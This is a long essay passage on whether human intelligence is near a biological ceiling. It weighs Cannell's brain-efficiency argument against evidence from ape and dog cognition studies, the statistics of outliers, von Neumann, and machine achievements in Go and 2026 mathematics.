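Cannell argues that the brain's slowness is sensible, since it lets the brain use an enormous memory on very little power. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, roughly a million times slower than a computer chip. But if a machine already uses close to the minimum energy for each operation, running it faster takes proportionally more power. A brain that ran 1,000 times faster would need 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. Cannell also notes that people can recognise a scene in between a tenth of a second and a second. Each step takes neurons about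 10 milliseconds, so the brain must do it in 100 steps or fewer, which leaves little room for a shorter method.

Cannell adds that heat stops the brain from being much smaller. Heat is a less convincing limit for a brain of the present size or somewhat larger. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through the brain each minute, and carrying away 20 watts warms that blood by less than half a degree. A brain that used twice the power would need twice the blood flow or would run slightly warmer.

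*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's claim that the brain is near the physical limits of energy efficiency. Cannell put the energy needed to erase a bit at about 50 times Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum, because a bit with only that minimum energy would flip at random. According to the paper, a reliable bit must hold more energy, but a well-designed machine could recover most of it. Cannell also assumed that machines would multiply numbers with noisy, continuously varying signals, as the brain does. A digital machine could in theory do the same multiplication with less than a ten-thousandth of the energy. Moving information also requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

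Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each operation as heat, and agreed to make that clearer. He doubts that computers that recover this energy will be practical soon. Both sides can be right, because the brain may be close to the best engineers could do with similar methods and still be far from the physical limit.

Physicists interviewed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, differ in a similar way. David Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use, because the brain uses so much energy (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020*, 2020). Jess Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and notes that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to send about five bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020).

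For human intelligence, the more important objection is that an efficient brain can still be small. If the brain does as much thinking as 10 watts allows, a 20-watt brain could presumably do more. One commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* suggests growing very large masses of brain tissue, and Cannell replies only that the technology is a long way off. He also denies believing that humans are close to the highest intelligence possible.

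He does have a reason to doubt that larger brains would help much. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that the brain has about 200 trillion connections, each storing around five bits, for a total of 10¹⁵ bits. He estimates that a person takes in the same amount of information over a lifetime, so a larger brain might have little more to store. In a later discussion he argued that the human brain is already too large for the amount of information it can learn from. He based this on research into how much text an AI language model of a given size needs to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

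A commenter objected that nobody can convert neurons and years of life into the units of that research, even to within a factor of ten. Engineers also use the rule to divide a fixed budget, and it doesn't imply that a larger model learns nothing more from the same text. Storing experience is only part of thinking, since two students can read the same book and one may notice a connection that the other misses.

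Cannell acknowledges the biggest gap in his argument, which is that it leaves out what he calls the mind's software, such as the methods people use to find new theories in physics. He also says there is a quite strong case that brains are inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers, and he names von Neumann as a possible exception. Von Neumann's neurons presumably used about as much energy as anyone else's and sent signals at about the same speed, so those properties alone would not explain why he was better at mathematics than most people.

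## Would the same argument, made about apes, have ruled out humans?

The same argument would have ruled out humans if it relies on a general rule that the most intelligent members of a species show how far intelligence can go. An observer of our ape ancestors who followed that rule would have concluded that no brain made of neurons could think much better than an ape's. The best defence is that humans pulled ahead through language and accumulated culture, a step that a lineage can perhaps take only once. But if that is right, the reason to expect a ceiling is the history of language, and the absence of vastly smarter people adds little further evidence.

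### An observer of apes

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago. If 10,000 apes were born each year (an invented figure), an observer at that time who had watched them for the previous ten million years would have seen 100 billion births, roughly as many as humans have had. By the same calculation as for people, the smartest ape should have been a little under 7 SDs above the ape average, with several others close behind. The observer would have seen no ape as far above these top apes as they were above the average.

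Cannell's five premises would have held about as well for apes as they do for humans. There were many births, and the apes presumably differed from one another. Selection had probably favoured intelligence, since the apes had to find ripe fruit and compete with clever neighbours. The observer would have noticed any outlier, and there was none. The observer would therefore have concluded that ape brains were probably near their ceiling, but some of those apes' descendants became intelligent enough to travel to the Moon.

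The observer would have been wrong about the neural ceiling, since human brains are also made of neurons. Apes may still have been close to their selection ceiling, which later rose when circumstances changed. The case also provides little evidence about the gene-pool ceiling, because our ancestors probably needed many new mutations to become human.

In the reply to Chollet that MIRI published, Yudkowsky asks why the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't prove that no human can reach the Moon. When people use Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that machines can't think, a standard reply is to ask why the same argument doesn't rule out humans. Yudkowsky models his question on that reply, and he applies it to several of Chollet's other arguments. For example, Chollet says that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating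 them, and Yudkowsky asks why this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky concludes that the limits of human variation don't generally reveal the limits of cognitive power. Anyone who thinks they do in a particular case has to explain why that case is an exception.

The ape case refutes the general rule that a species with no vastly smarter members must be near the neural ceiling, but it doesn't show that humans are below that ceiling. If a species far below the ceiling also has no vast outliers, their absence among humans hardly changes the odds that we are near it. The ape case also doesn't address arguments for a ceiling that rest on other evidence, such as Cannell's claims about the brain's efficiency.

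### How much do apes differ from one another?

Psychologists can't test extinct apes, but Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested their living relatives. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, they gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. Relative to the average score, individuals varied by about the same amount in all three species. The researchers had not expected this, because apes are genetically much more varied than people.

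Herrmann and Call (2012), in *Are there geniuses among the apes?*, found one chimpanzee whose performance across many tasks was exceptional for her species. Williams (2012) identifies her as Natasha, who lived at a sanctuary in Uganda. Her caretakers, who didn't run the tests, had consistently ranked her as the smartest. Yirka (2012), in *New intellectual testing regimen identifies 'exceptional' chimp*, reports that she escaped from enclosures, once used branches to find out whether an electric fence was on, and sometimes squirted visitors with water.

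Natasha's scores are less remarkable than they sound. The highest of 106 scores drawn from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 SDs above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 138. Herrmann told Williams that Natasha might have happened to do well on every task, and that other chimpanzees could probably match her. The caretakers' ranking is some evidence against luck, though they knew only the apes in their own sanctuary.

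Herrmann and Call found no general factor like *g*. Their apes had clusters of related abilities, such as one for learning and one for drawing inferences, but an ape that was good with tools wasn't necessarily good at copying people. Apes that excel at everything should be rarer when abilities are less closely related. If four abilities are unrelated, only about one ape in 3.7 million will be more than 2 standard deviations above average in all of them, compared with one in 44 if the four always go together.

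Other researchers did find a general factor. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 tasks to 99 captive chimpanzees whose family relationships they knew. Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* reports that the main common component accounted for 23.6% of the variation in scores and had a heritability of 0.54. In *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable* (2014), Hopkins and colleagues add that some of the same genes seem to affect several abilities. Hopkins told The Conversation that chimpanzees appear to have a *g* factor, as humans do. It is a weaker one, since *g* accounts for about 40% of the variation in people. Thirteen unrelated tasks would also produce a main component of about 13% by chance in a sample this small. (The smartest chimpanzee Hopkins had met was Austin, who, he told National Geographic (2014), fetched a flashlight to see further down his own throat.)

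Unreliable tests may explain part of the disagreement. Errors in measurement weaken correlations according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a test with a reliability of 1 has no error. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, measured reliability by giving 43 apes the same tasks every two weeks for a year and a half. Most tasks had a reliability of about 0.75, but choosing the larger amount of food had only 0.47. A true correlation of 0.5 between that task and one of the others would look like 0.3. Once the researchers removed measurement error, more than 75% of the differences between apes were stable over time, and the abilities they could compare were correlated.

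Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks and again got a different result. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, they tested 48 apes of four species ten times. Scores on non-social tasks had substantial positive correlations, but scores on social tasks were unrelated to each other or to anything else. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn says that nobody has designed tests specifically to measure the different parts of ape cognition. So apes probably have something like a general factor for physical reasoning, but whether it extends to social skills is unclear.

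Wild chimpanzees also differ from one another in lasting ways. *Reliable long-term individual variation in wild chimpanzee technological efficiency* used 25 years of video from Guinea and found that some individuals were consistently more efficient than others at cracking nuts.

All these samples are tiny. The largest open collection of data on ape cognition combines 150 publications but covers only slightly more than 80 apes, according to Neuroscience News. Psychologists therefore know roughly what the smartest ape in a hundred can do, but have no idea what the smartest in a billion could do.

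### How far are the best apes from humans?

The gap between humans and apes depends on the task and on the age of the humans. In the 2007 study, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74% and the chimpanzees 36%.

The published statistics imply that social scores within a species had a standard deviation of roughly 12 percentage points, so the average child scored about 3 standard deviations above the average chimpanzee. If chimpanzee scores follow a normal curve, around one chimpanzee in a thousand should do as well as an average two-year-old. The gap at that age isn't much larger than the differences among the apes.

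The gap between humans and other apes grows quickly with age. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reviews experiments on learning to pick the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, while children aged three to five needed about 203 and six-year-olds 96. Kanzi, a bonobo trained to use symbols, could understand sentences, but his own utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old child's. Human adults know tens of thousands of words, and the distance between the chimpanzee Natasha and a person who can do algebra can't be measured in standard deviations of chimpanzee ability.

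Even an observer with a complete set of ape test scores could not have predicted human intelligence, because the best apes would have scored only somewhat higher than the others.

The tests are open to criticism. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* likens the claim that children are inherently more socially intelligent than apes to the claims of early IQ testers, who mistook effects of upbringing for inborn ability. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies got similar results whether apes interacted with people or with other apes, and that the children were shyer than the apes during testing. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as great apes on comparable tasks. That is impressive for ravens, but it may also mean that the tasks are too simple to show everything an ape can do.

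### Dogs that know the names of their toys

Some species do have striking outliers. Most dogs learn commands such as "sit" but not the names of objects. Fugazza, Dror and colleagues (2021, *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*) asked the owners of 34 ordinary family dogs to spend three months teaching them the names of two toys. Only one dog succeeded, a Border collie named Oliva, who learned 21 more names in two months. The researchers also searched the world for two years and found six dogs that already knew many names. All six passed easily, and one, Whisky, fetched the right toy 54 times out of 59.

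The difference seems to be one of kind rather than degree, since typical dogs learned practically no names. Training doesn't seem to explain it, because almost all the owners of the six gifted dogs said the dogs had picked up names during play before anyone tried to teach them. All seven successful dogs were Border collies, but so were 18 of the 34 typical dogs. Fugazza and colleagues compare the skill to absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing a reference note, which fewer than one person in 10,000 has.

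Later studies found more such dogs and more abilities. *Acquisition and long-term memory of object names* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of six dogs that typically learned up to 12 new names in a week and remembered them two months later. By 2023 Dror and colleagues had recruited 41 gifted dogs with the public's help (*A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence*). *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2026) shows that some gifted dogs can learn a toy's name by overhearing people talk about it, as toddlers do from about 18 months. Chaser, another Border collie and the best-known case, learned more than 1,000 names (Gibeault, *What Is a Gifted Word Learner Dog, and Do You Have One?*).

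These dogs show that a small sample can mislead. Someone who had tested only the 33 dogs that failed would have concluded that dogs can't learn the names of objects. The dogs also weaken the premise that people would notice an outlier, because a gifted dog looks like any other if its owner never names its toys. A gifted person might likewise never come across the one problem that would reveal the gift.

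But the dogs give hardly any information about a ceiling. Chaser was far better than other dogs at learning names and far worse than an ordinary schoolchild, so a species can produce outliers while its best members remain a long way below what neurons can do. Apes are also a long way below that limit, though the outliers seen among them so far are milder. The dogs also don't show that a whole new mental organ can appear in one animal, which is very unlikely because reproduction shuffles genes. Fugazza and colleagues note that absolute pitch seems to depend on the size of one area of the brain, so a difference of kind in what people can do may come from a difference of degree in their brains.

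### Could the jump happen only once?

Cannell can answer the ape case with his view that our ancestors' larger brains mattered because they made language and accumulated knowledge possible, a change that has already happened.

The online essay *How Smart Are Humans?*, which its author labels "free speculation", develops the same idea. It supposes that only humans have an inborn ability for complex language, and that we are otherwise only about 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. This would be enough to explain why only humans have built rockets, because humans without language couldn't go to space either. The author wouldn't be surprised if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. If language was a single, all-or-nothing change, later changes need not produce another gain that large.

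A small model shows why passing on knowledge could make such a difference. Suppose each generation makes *n* discoveries and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. After many generations, the stock of knowledge settles at

*n* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If a group keeps half of its knowledge each generation, its stock levels off at 2*n*, where *n* is the amount each generation adds. A group that keeps 99% levels off at 100*n*, which is 50 times as much, although its members are no more inventive. If nothing is lost, the stock grows for as long as people can keep up with it. A species can go from losing most of its knowledge to losing almost none only once, and on this view humans have done it.

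The 2007 study of apes and toddlers supports part of this defence. Herrmann and colleagues designed it to test whether humans have more general intelligence than apes or special skills for learning from others. The children's advantage was greatest when they had to copy a solution someone had just shown them. They succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 10% for chimpanzees. Chimpanzees were better at using a stick to reach a reward, succeeding 74% of the time to the children's 23%. The researchers suggest that humans begin with roughly ape-like physical reasoning and a special talent for learning from other people, and that culture supplies most of the rest. They think a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

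However, the children were two and a half, while the chimpanzees were ten on average, so equal scores don't mean that the two species have equal potential. The children also did better on three physical tasks that required them to work out a hidden cause, such as which cup contained food when one rattled. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human ability may be an understanding of hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

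Evidence about humans without language is poor. The essay discusses Genie, an American girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation and never fully learned a language. But she had also suffered severe abuse, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the lack of language. A commenter adds that children in other cases may have had disabilities from birth.

### Is language a cause or a result?

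The defence is much weaker if language itself came from a general improvement in thinking, as Cantlon and Piantadosi argue it did. They think humans differ from other primates mainly in *information capacity*, the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They attribute the difference to humans having more neurons in the cortex, packed more densely.

Their evidence is that humans do better even on simple tasks that involve neither language nor other people. In one kind of memory test, pigeons forget about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as humans. Baboons could repeat a sequence of three or four taps, and people up to six. *How Smart Are Humans?* says that chimpanzees have much better short-term memory than we do, but Cantlon and Piantadosi report that in the best-known experiment, which tested memory for where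 numerals had flashed on a screen, chimpanzees with a year of practice did about as well as people with five numerals and worse with six (65% correct against 80%).

A modest increase in capacity can look like a new kind of ability. To see that ABBA and CDDC follow the same rule, a learner has to keep four letters in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi ran a computer model that searched short sequences for rules. A learner that could remember fewer than four or five items found almost none, because sequences that short usually had no rule simpler than the sequence itself. With slightly more memory, the learner began to find rules. Grammar might have become learnable in the same way.

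The partial successes of apes and monkeys fit this account. Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can solve simple analogies, and macaques can learn to group symbols in a hierarchy with extra training. These successes would be surprising if language depended on one new mechanism that apes and monkeys completely lack.

The equal scores on physical tasks in the 2007 study are harder for Cantlon and Piantadosi to explain, since more capacity should help with everything. They suggest that young children have not yet developed much of their capacity, and that learning from others is especially demanding because the learner can't control the pace. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the two kinds of learning across enough species to test it. People also have advantages over apes in these experiments, such as being able to silently name the items they are trying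 to remember.

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, our ancestors became human by gaining more of a capacity that apes already had, so a further increase might help again. People still run into limits of this kind. "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" is grammatical. It means that a mouse saw a chef, the chef attacked a senator and the senator laughed. The rule behind it is simple, but hardly anyone can follow the sentence at normal speed. A brain with greater capacity could follow it, and might also notice patterns in nature that are too long for us to notice. Cantlon and Piantadosi don't claim that a second increase would matter as much as the first, and they say their theory isn't about differences within a species.

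### Could culture work better than it does?

Even if language and culture explain nearly the whole gap, human culture may be a poor version of what is possible. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* contrasts the difficulty of training a student to the level of an unusually accomplished person with AI systems, which could copy knowledge directly from one to another. The commenter adds that our ancestors probably began to advance rapidly as soon as they had a barely adequate way of passing on knowledge. This extends to language Bostrom's argument that humans are probably the stupidest species that could build a civilisation.

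The same point applies to brains. In the model, a group that loses no knowledge can still differ from another in how much each generation discovers and how fast its members learn. Suppose a scientist has 60 years in which to study and work. If it takes 20 years to learn what others know, 40 are left for new discoveries, and someone who learns twice as fast has 50. Once there is so much to know that learning it takes 50 years, the ordinary scientist has 10 years left and the fast learner 35. Faster learning therefore becomes more valuable as knowledge accumulates, which is the opposite of what Cannell expects from better brains. (Scientists can specialise to avoid some of the delay, but then nobody knows enough to connect distant fields.)

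The essay agrees that such advantages would be large but distinguishes them from greater intelligence. The distinction matters little for deciding whether a mind could do far more than humans. It matters more for Cannell's claim about the brain, because culture could improve a great deal without changing how well a single brain thinks.

Still, the defence explains why humans might be a special case, as Yudkowsky asked, but that explanation has nothing to do with von Neumann. If language was a one-time gain, another such gain would be unlikely even if someone ten times as capable as von Neumann had lived. If language wasn't a one-time gain, the absence of such a person is no more reassuring than the absence of a chimpanzee Einstein once was.

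### How wide is the human range?

Another defence is that people vary far more than apes ever did, so human births have covered much more of what is possible. Yudkowsky thinks the opposite, and draws a scale of intelligence on which the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same point, while a mouse and a chimpanzee are far from humans.

AI Impacts argues that the human range is wide compared with what lies below it. On most tasks, people perform at every level from complete inability to the human best. Computers have also crossed the human range slowly in several games. Chess programs took about forty years to go from 1300 Elo, a weak club player's level, to 2800, and Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. If the difference between a poor player and a champion were tiny, programs should have crossed it quickly.

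AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a program took only two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best. A more basic problem is that no chimpanzee can play chess, so the Elo scale starts above every ape and can't measure the gap. Much of the lower part of the human range also comes from injuries and illnesses, which widen the range but provide no test of better brains.

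Even a wide range of human intelligence would not show where the ceiling is, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that it would. Chimpanzees' test scores varied about as much as children's, relative to the average, but that variation didn't indicate how intelligent their human relatives would become. Running is a clearer example because everyone agrees on how to measure speed. AI Impacts notes that the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. That is a very wide range, but a cheetah is still more than twice as fast as the fastest person.

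## What would an unprecedented outlier show if one appeared?

A single person far more intelligent than von Neumann would prove that human intelligence can go at least that high, but the absence of such a person can't prove that it doesn't, because a level of ability can be possible without anyone having reached it. What else we could learn from an outlier depends on what caused their ability. Machines already surpass the best unaided humans in some mental abilities, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how good a human brain could be.

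### Why one case is enough

Before 1954 nobody was known to have run a mile in under four minutes, which was weak evidence that nobody could. Roger Bannister showed it was possible by doing it once. Similarly, suppose someone thinks the neural ceiling is equally likely to be at 6, 8, 10 or 12 SDs above average. A person at 9 SDs would rule out 6 and 8. Finding nobody at 9 SDs would hardly change the four probabilities, because a normal distribution would almost never produce such a person even if the ceiling were higher.

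A reported outlier would have to be genuine. If intelligence follows a normal curve, the chance that anyone alive today is at least 8 standard deviations above average is roughly 1 in 200,000. Suppose the chance that fraud or a faulty test produces a convincing false report is 1 in 10,000. The first such report would be about 20 times more likely to be false than true, and only repeated, independent tests could reverse those odds.

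An outlier would also become the new reference point. If someone 9 SDs above the mean lived to 80 and nobody surpassed them, a later writer could repeat Cannell's argument with that person in von Neumann's place, and the argument would be no stronger than it is now.

Any human outlier would show that the neural and absolute ceilings are at least as high as that person's intelligence, because every human brain is made of neurons. What the outlier would show about the gene-pool and selection ceilings depends on where the ability came from and how it affected the person's chances of having children.

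### Outliers from ordinary variation

A person at 7 SDs would be only mildly surprising, since the chance that at least one has already been born is about 14%. A person at 8 SDs would be extraordinarily unlikely. If that person's ability came from an unusually good mixture of existing gene variants, the gene-pool ceiling must be at least that high. But this would raise the known minimum for the ceiling only slightly, since in the model with 10,000 places even this person's genome should be only about 4% of the way to the best possible one.

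Geneticists could read the person's DNA to look for the cause, but today's genetic scores would not settle it. If a score explains 10% of the differences in ability, someone 8 SDs above average in ability should have a score about 2.5 SDs above average, a level roughly one person in 175 reaches. A high score would therefore be consistent with ordinary genetic variation but would not prove that it was the cause, while an average score would suggest another cause.

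Someone at 12 SDs would be much harder to explain. A normal curve implies about one such person in 6 × 10³² births, so either the ability had some unusual cause or the upper tail is far thicker than a normal curve's. A thicker tail would strengthen Cannell's argument, because the absence of anyone well beyond the new record-holder would then be better evidence of a ceiling.

No ordinary IQ test could measure this person, because there will never be enough people to establish a rank of one in 10³². Psychologists would need tasks whose difficulty they can work out without comparing people. One possible task is following nested sentences. The sentence about the senator, the chef and the mouse has two levels of nesting, so a person who could follow ten levels at normal speed would clearly have a greater capacity.

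The tasks would also have to be unfamiliar. In an experiment from around 1980, an American student practised repeating strings of digits for more than 200 hours and went from seven digits to almost 80. That is dozens of standard deviations above the average for ordinary people, but he could still repeat only about six letters.

Contests against teams would also be a useful check. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum. He takes this as evidence that human brains combine poorly. An outlier who regularly solved problems faster than teams of specialists would be hard to dismiss as someone who had done well on one test.

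### An outlier with a new mutation

If the ability came from a new mutation, it would not set a minimum for the gene-pool ceiling as it was before the person's birth. The mutation would raise that ceiling by adding a new variant to the gene pool. The person would also weaken Cannell's selection premise, because selection had not produced a much better brain that was one small genetic change away. The premise would be weakened only to a limited extent, since the same mutation might have appeared before and died out by chance, as most new mutations do even when helpful.

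To find the responsible mutation, researchers could start by comparing the outlier's DNA with the parents'. They would find about 60 new changes, nearly all of them irrelevant. Each of the outlier's children would inherit about half of these, so researchers could look for a change carried by every exceptional child and by none of the others. With six children, about one change would fit that pattern by chance. With ten, the expected number of chance matches would drop to about 0.06. Few families are that large, so researchers would probably need grandchildren or an unrelated person with the same mutation.

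### An outlier who is ill or infertile

Suppose the most intelligent person ever born had severe epilepsy and could not have children. Neurons would still have produced that ability, so the neural ceiling would be at least that high. The case would be only weak evidence that the selection ceiling is lower, because many people of ordinary ability also have epilepsy or are infertile.

Chollet noted in his essay that people with very high IQs are more likely to have certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replied that he would expect the same of chimpanzees with very high IQs, and that this would not mean chimpanzees were near the ultimate limit. Any biological system is more likely to break down outside the conditions it evolved for. (The large studies of people with IQs above 130 found no general excess of mental illness in any case.)

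Doctors could learn more by treating the illness. If a drug stopped the seizures and the ability remained, the two would be separable. If the ability disappeared too, there might be a trade-off, though the drug could also have dulled the person's thinking.

Measuring the selection ceiling takes far more people, because it depends on average numbers of children, so one childless genius is practically no evidence about it. Suppose people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and high ability lowers the average by 1%. Researchers would need almost 90,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

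### Several record-holders at one level

A sudden end to the distribution would be much more convincing evidence of a ceiling than people crowded together at the top. Crowding could be evidence too, but some is normal even without a ceiling. Among 8 billion people, a normal curve puts about 2,300 above 5 SDs, of whom about 1,400 should also be above 5.1. If psychologists found nearly a thousand people between those two levels and nobody higher, something would almost certainly be keeping people from going higher.

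People might seem to stop at the same level only because the test was too easy. If harder questions made no difference, the next explanations to consider would be education and the brain itself. If people with very different genetic scores all stopped at the same level, a shortage of helpful variants could not be the reason, and diminishing returns in the brain would become more likely.

### A person produced by selection or editing

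Embryo selection and gene editing would let scientists choose an unusual genome instead of waiting for one. A person whose helpful variants all came from the existing human gene pool would show that the gene pool's ceiling is at least as high as that person's intelligence. If scientists added a variant no human had ever carried, the result would be evidence only about what neurons can do.

Such a person could also show whether the effects of variants keep adding up, which is the biggest open question about the best possible genome. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, the shortfall at 3 SDs was too small to detect. At an additive score of 20 SDs, ability would be only 12.6 SDs, a shortfall of more than 100 IQ points.

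A small gain would be harder to confirm, because siblings differ a good deal even without editing. To detect an improvement of 1 SD, researchers would need to compare roughly 16 edited people with 16 unedited ones. If an edited person had ordinary ability, that would also be hard to interpret, because the editors might have chosen variants that predict intelligence without causing it.

### Was von Neumann such an outlier?

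Some of von Neumann's colleagues spoke of him almost as a different kind of being. Blair (1957), in *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary for *Life* magazine, quotes the physicist Hans Bethe as having sometimes wondered whether such a brain indicated "a species superior to that of man". *Biographies of Von Neumann. Was he a new species?* reproduces a stronger version from the jacket of a later biography, in which Bethe says he had "always thought" that von Neumann belonged to a new species. Praise is usually generous in obituaries and on book jackets.

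The physicist Edward Teller made a similar comparison in a filmed interview, which Hoffman dates to 1966 in *Genius Edward Teller Describes 1950s Genius John Von Neumann*. Von Neumann could talk to Teller's three-year-old son on the boy's own terms, and Teller sometimes wondered whether von Neumann did much the same with everyone else. Teller also offered a more ordinary explanation, that his friend succeeded because he enjoyed thinking more than almost anything else, and people do well at what they like.

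Eugene Wigner, another Nobel-winning physicist, had known von Neumann since they were at school together. In *Interview of Eugene Wigner* (Kuhn, 1963), he says that most scientists, including Einstein, stand out more for their interest and persistence than for their ability, and that von Neumann was the exception. Wigner also compares the two men in his memoirs, excerpted in Goodreads' *The Recollections Of Eugene P. Wigner Quotes*. He had never known a mind as quick as von Neumann's, but he thought Einstein's understanding was deeper and more original.

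Cannell thinks von Neumann was a regular genius with a talent for rapid mental calculation that made him seem more capable than he was. In his view, that talent was very useful before computers were common but would be less of an advantage today. Someone can calculate quickly without being a genius. Zacharias Dase, a nineteenth-century German performer, could multiply two eight-digit numbers in his head in 54 seconds, but he isn't remembered as a great mathematician.

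The mathematician Paul Halmos, once von Neumann's assistant, gives Cannell only partial support. In *The Legend of John von Neumann*, Halmos (1973) says that von Neumann was especially proud of his skill with numbers, but was equally quick with abstract proofs. He recalls a lecture in which von Neumann stopped to check whether four possible cases could all occur, which took the audience about ten seconds and von Neumann two. This is one of the few stories that include a measurement, though von Neumann had largely created the subject of the lecture. Halmos warns that many of the other stories cannot be verified.

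Halmos also notes that von Neumann knew little number theory and once failed to recognise a standard diagram of a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface familiar to most graduate students. A colleague told Blair that if a problem bored von Neumann, he solved it immediately or not at all, though he worked much longer on subjects he cared about.

All this testimony compares von Neumann with the scientists his colleagues knew, so at most it shows that he came first among them. Even if he was the ablest of the 2.5 billion people alive in 1950, we would expect him to be only about 6.1 SDs above average. If only 100 million of those people had a good enough education to compete, the figure would be about 5.6. Ordinary human variation could explain either figure without a new species. Halmos reaches a similar conclusion, calling von Neumann's greatness "the human kind", meaning that von Neumann did what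 everyone can do, but far better.

### AlphaGo Zero

Machines provide clearer examples of performance beyond the human range. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and after three days it was far better than any person. Yudkowsky points out that no human, "not even John von Neumann", could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten its greatest masters. He treats this as further evidence that the best human performance is an unreliable guide to the limits of thought.

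Cannell replies that Go is a special case. A small, fast network can predict its tiny world about as well as a huge network can, he says, so most of a human brain is wasted on it. AlphaGo Zero also practiced much more. It played nearly five million games in those three days, while a person playing ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Cannell argues that the real world is vastly more complicated than Go, and that a network as large as the brain is well suited to it. When he wrote in 2023, language models trained with roughly as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime had captured only part of human intelligence.

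One commenter doubted Cannell's description of Go because the best programs combine a network with a search through possible moves. But even if Cannell is right about Go, his reply doesn't refute the main point, which is that millions of people had played the game over thousands of years and their best play was nowhere near the limit. His reply works better as a defence of the brain's efficiency, since no person could live long enough to practise as much as AlphaGo Zero did.

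### What machines did in 2026

Mathematics allows far more possibilities than Go, since a proof can be any length and use any idea. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproven since 1859. He had worked with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Alpöge says he steered Claude towards a simpler problem that suggested the right approach, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

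The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical reasoning. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled it within about a day and that several independent programs confirmed it was valid. This partly answers the worry that people might not recognise a mind far beyond their own, because they can when it produces results that are easier to check than to find, such as proofs or wins at Go. A great philosopher or military planner might be much harder to identify.

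Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude made a serious attempt at the same problem in August and failed, although it made progress on a related question. That failure did not mark a limit, since Claude had succeeded by November.

AI systems had other successes in 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the Navier–Stokes result as only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI systems also proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s that some algebraic expressions can't be calculated efficiently. Others got perfect scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that is weaker evidence, because some human contestants also get full marks and a perfect score can't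 show who is better.

Performance outside mathematics was less consistent. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that leading models still fell short on research tasks drawn from its own work. This gives Cannell's distinction some support. In mathematics, as in Go, a machine can often find out quickly whether an attempt has worked, whereas much research requires judging which questions and findings matter. But the tested models' failure at such tasks is another missing outlier, and it is poor evidence about what any machine could ever do.

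### Which ceilings do machines test?

The absolute ceiling is therefore above the best unaided human performance in Go and in at least some kinds of mathematics. These results make it much harder to argue that human performance is generally close to the limit, though they don't establish that a mind could beat the best humans at every ability. The models needed data centres and far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which matters when comparing their efficiency with the brain's. It doesn't affect the absolute ceiling, which is the limit for a mind with any resources that physics permits.

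Questions about the other ceilings remain open because they concern living people and brains. A jet shows that flight can be faster than any bird's, but not whether swifts could fly faster with better muscles and feathers. Similarly, a proof by Claude involves no human gene variants, so it can't show what the best combination of them would produce. It is also no evidence about whether more intelligent people have more children.

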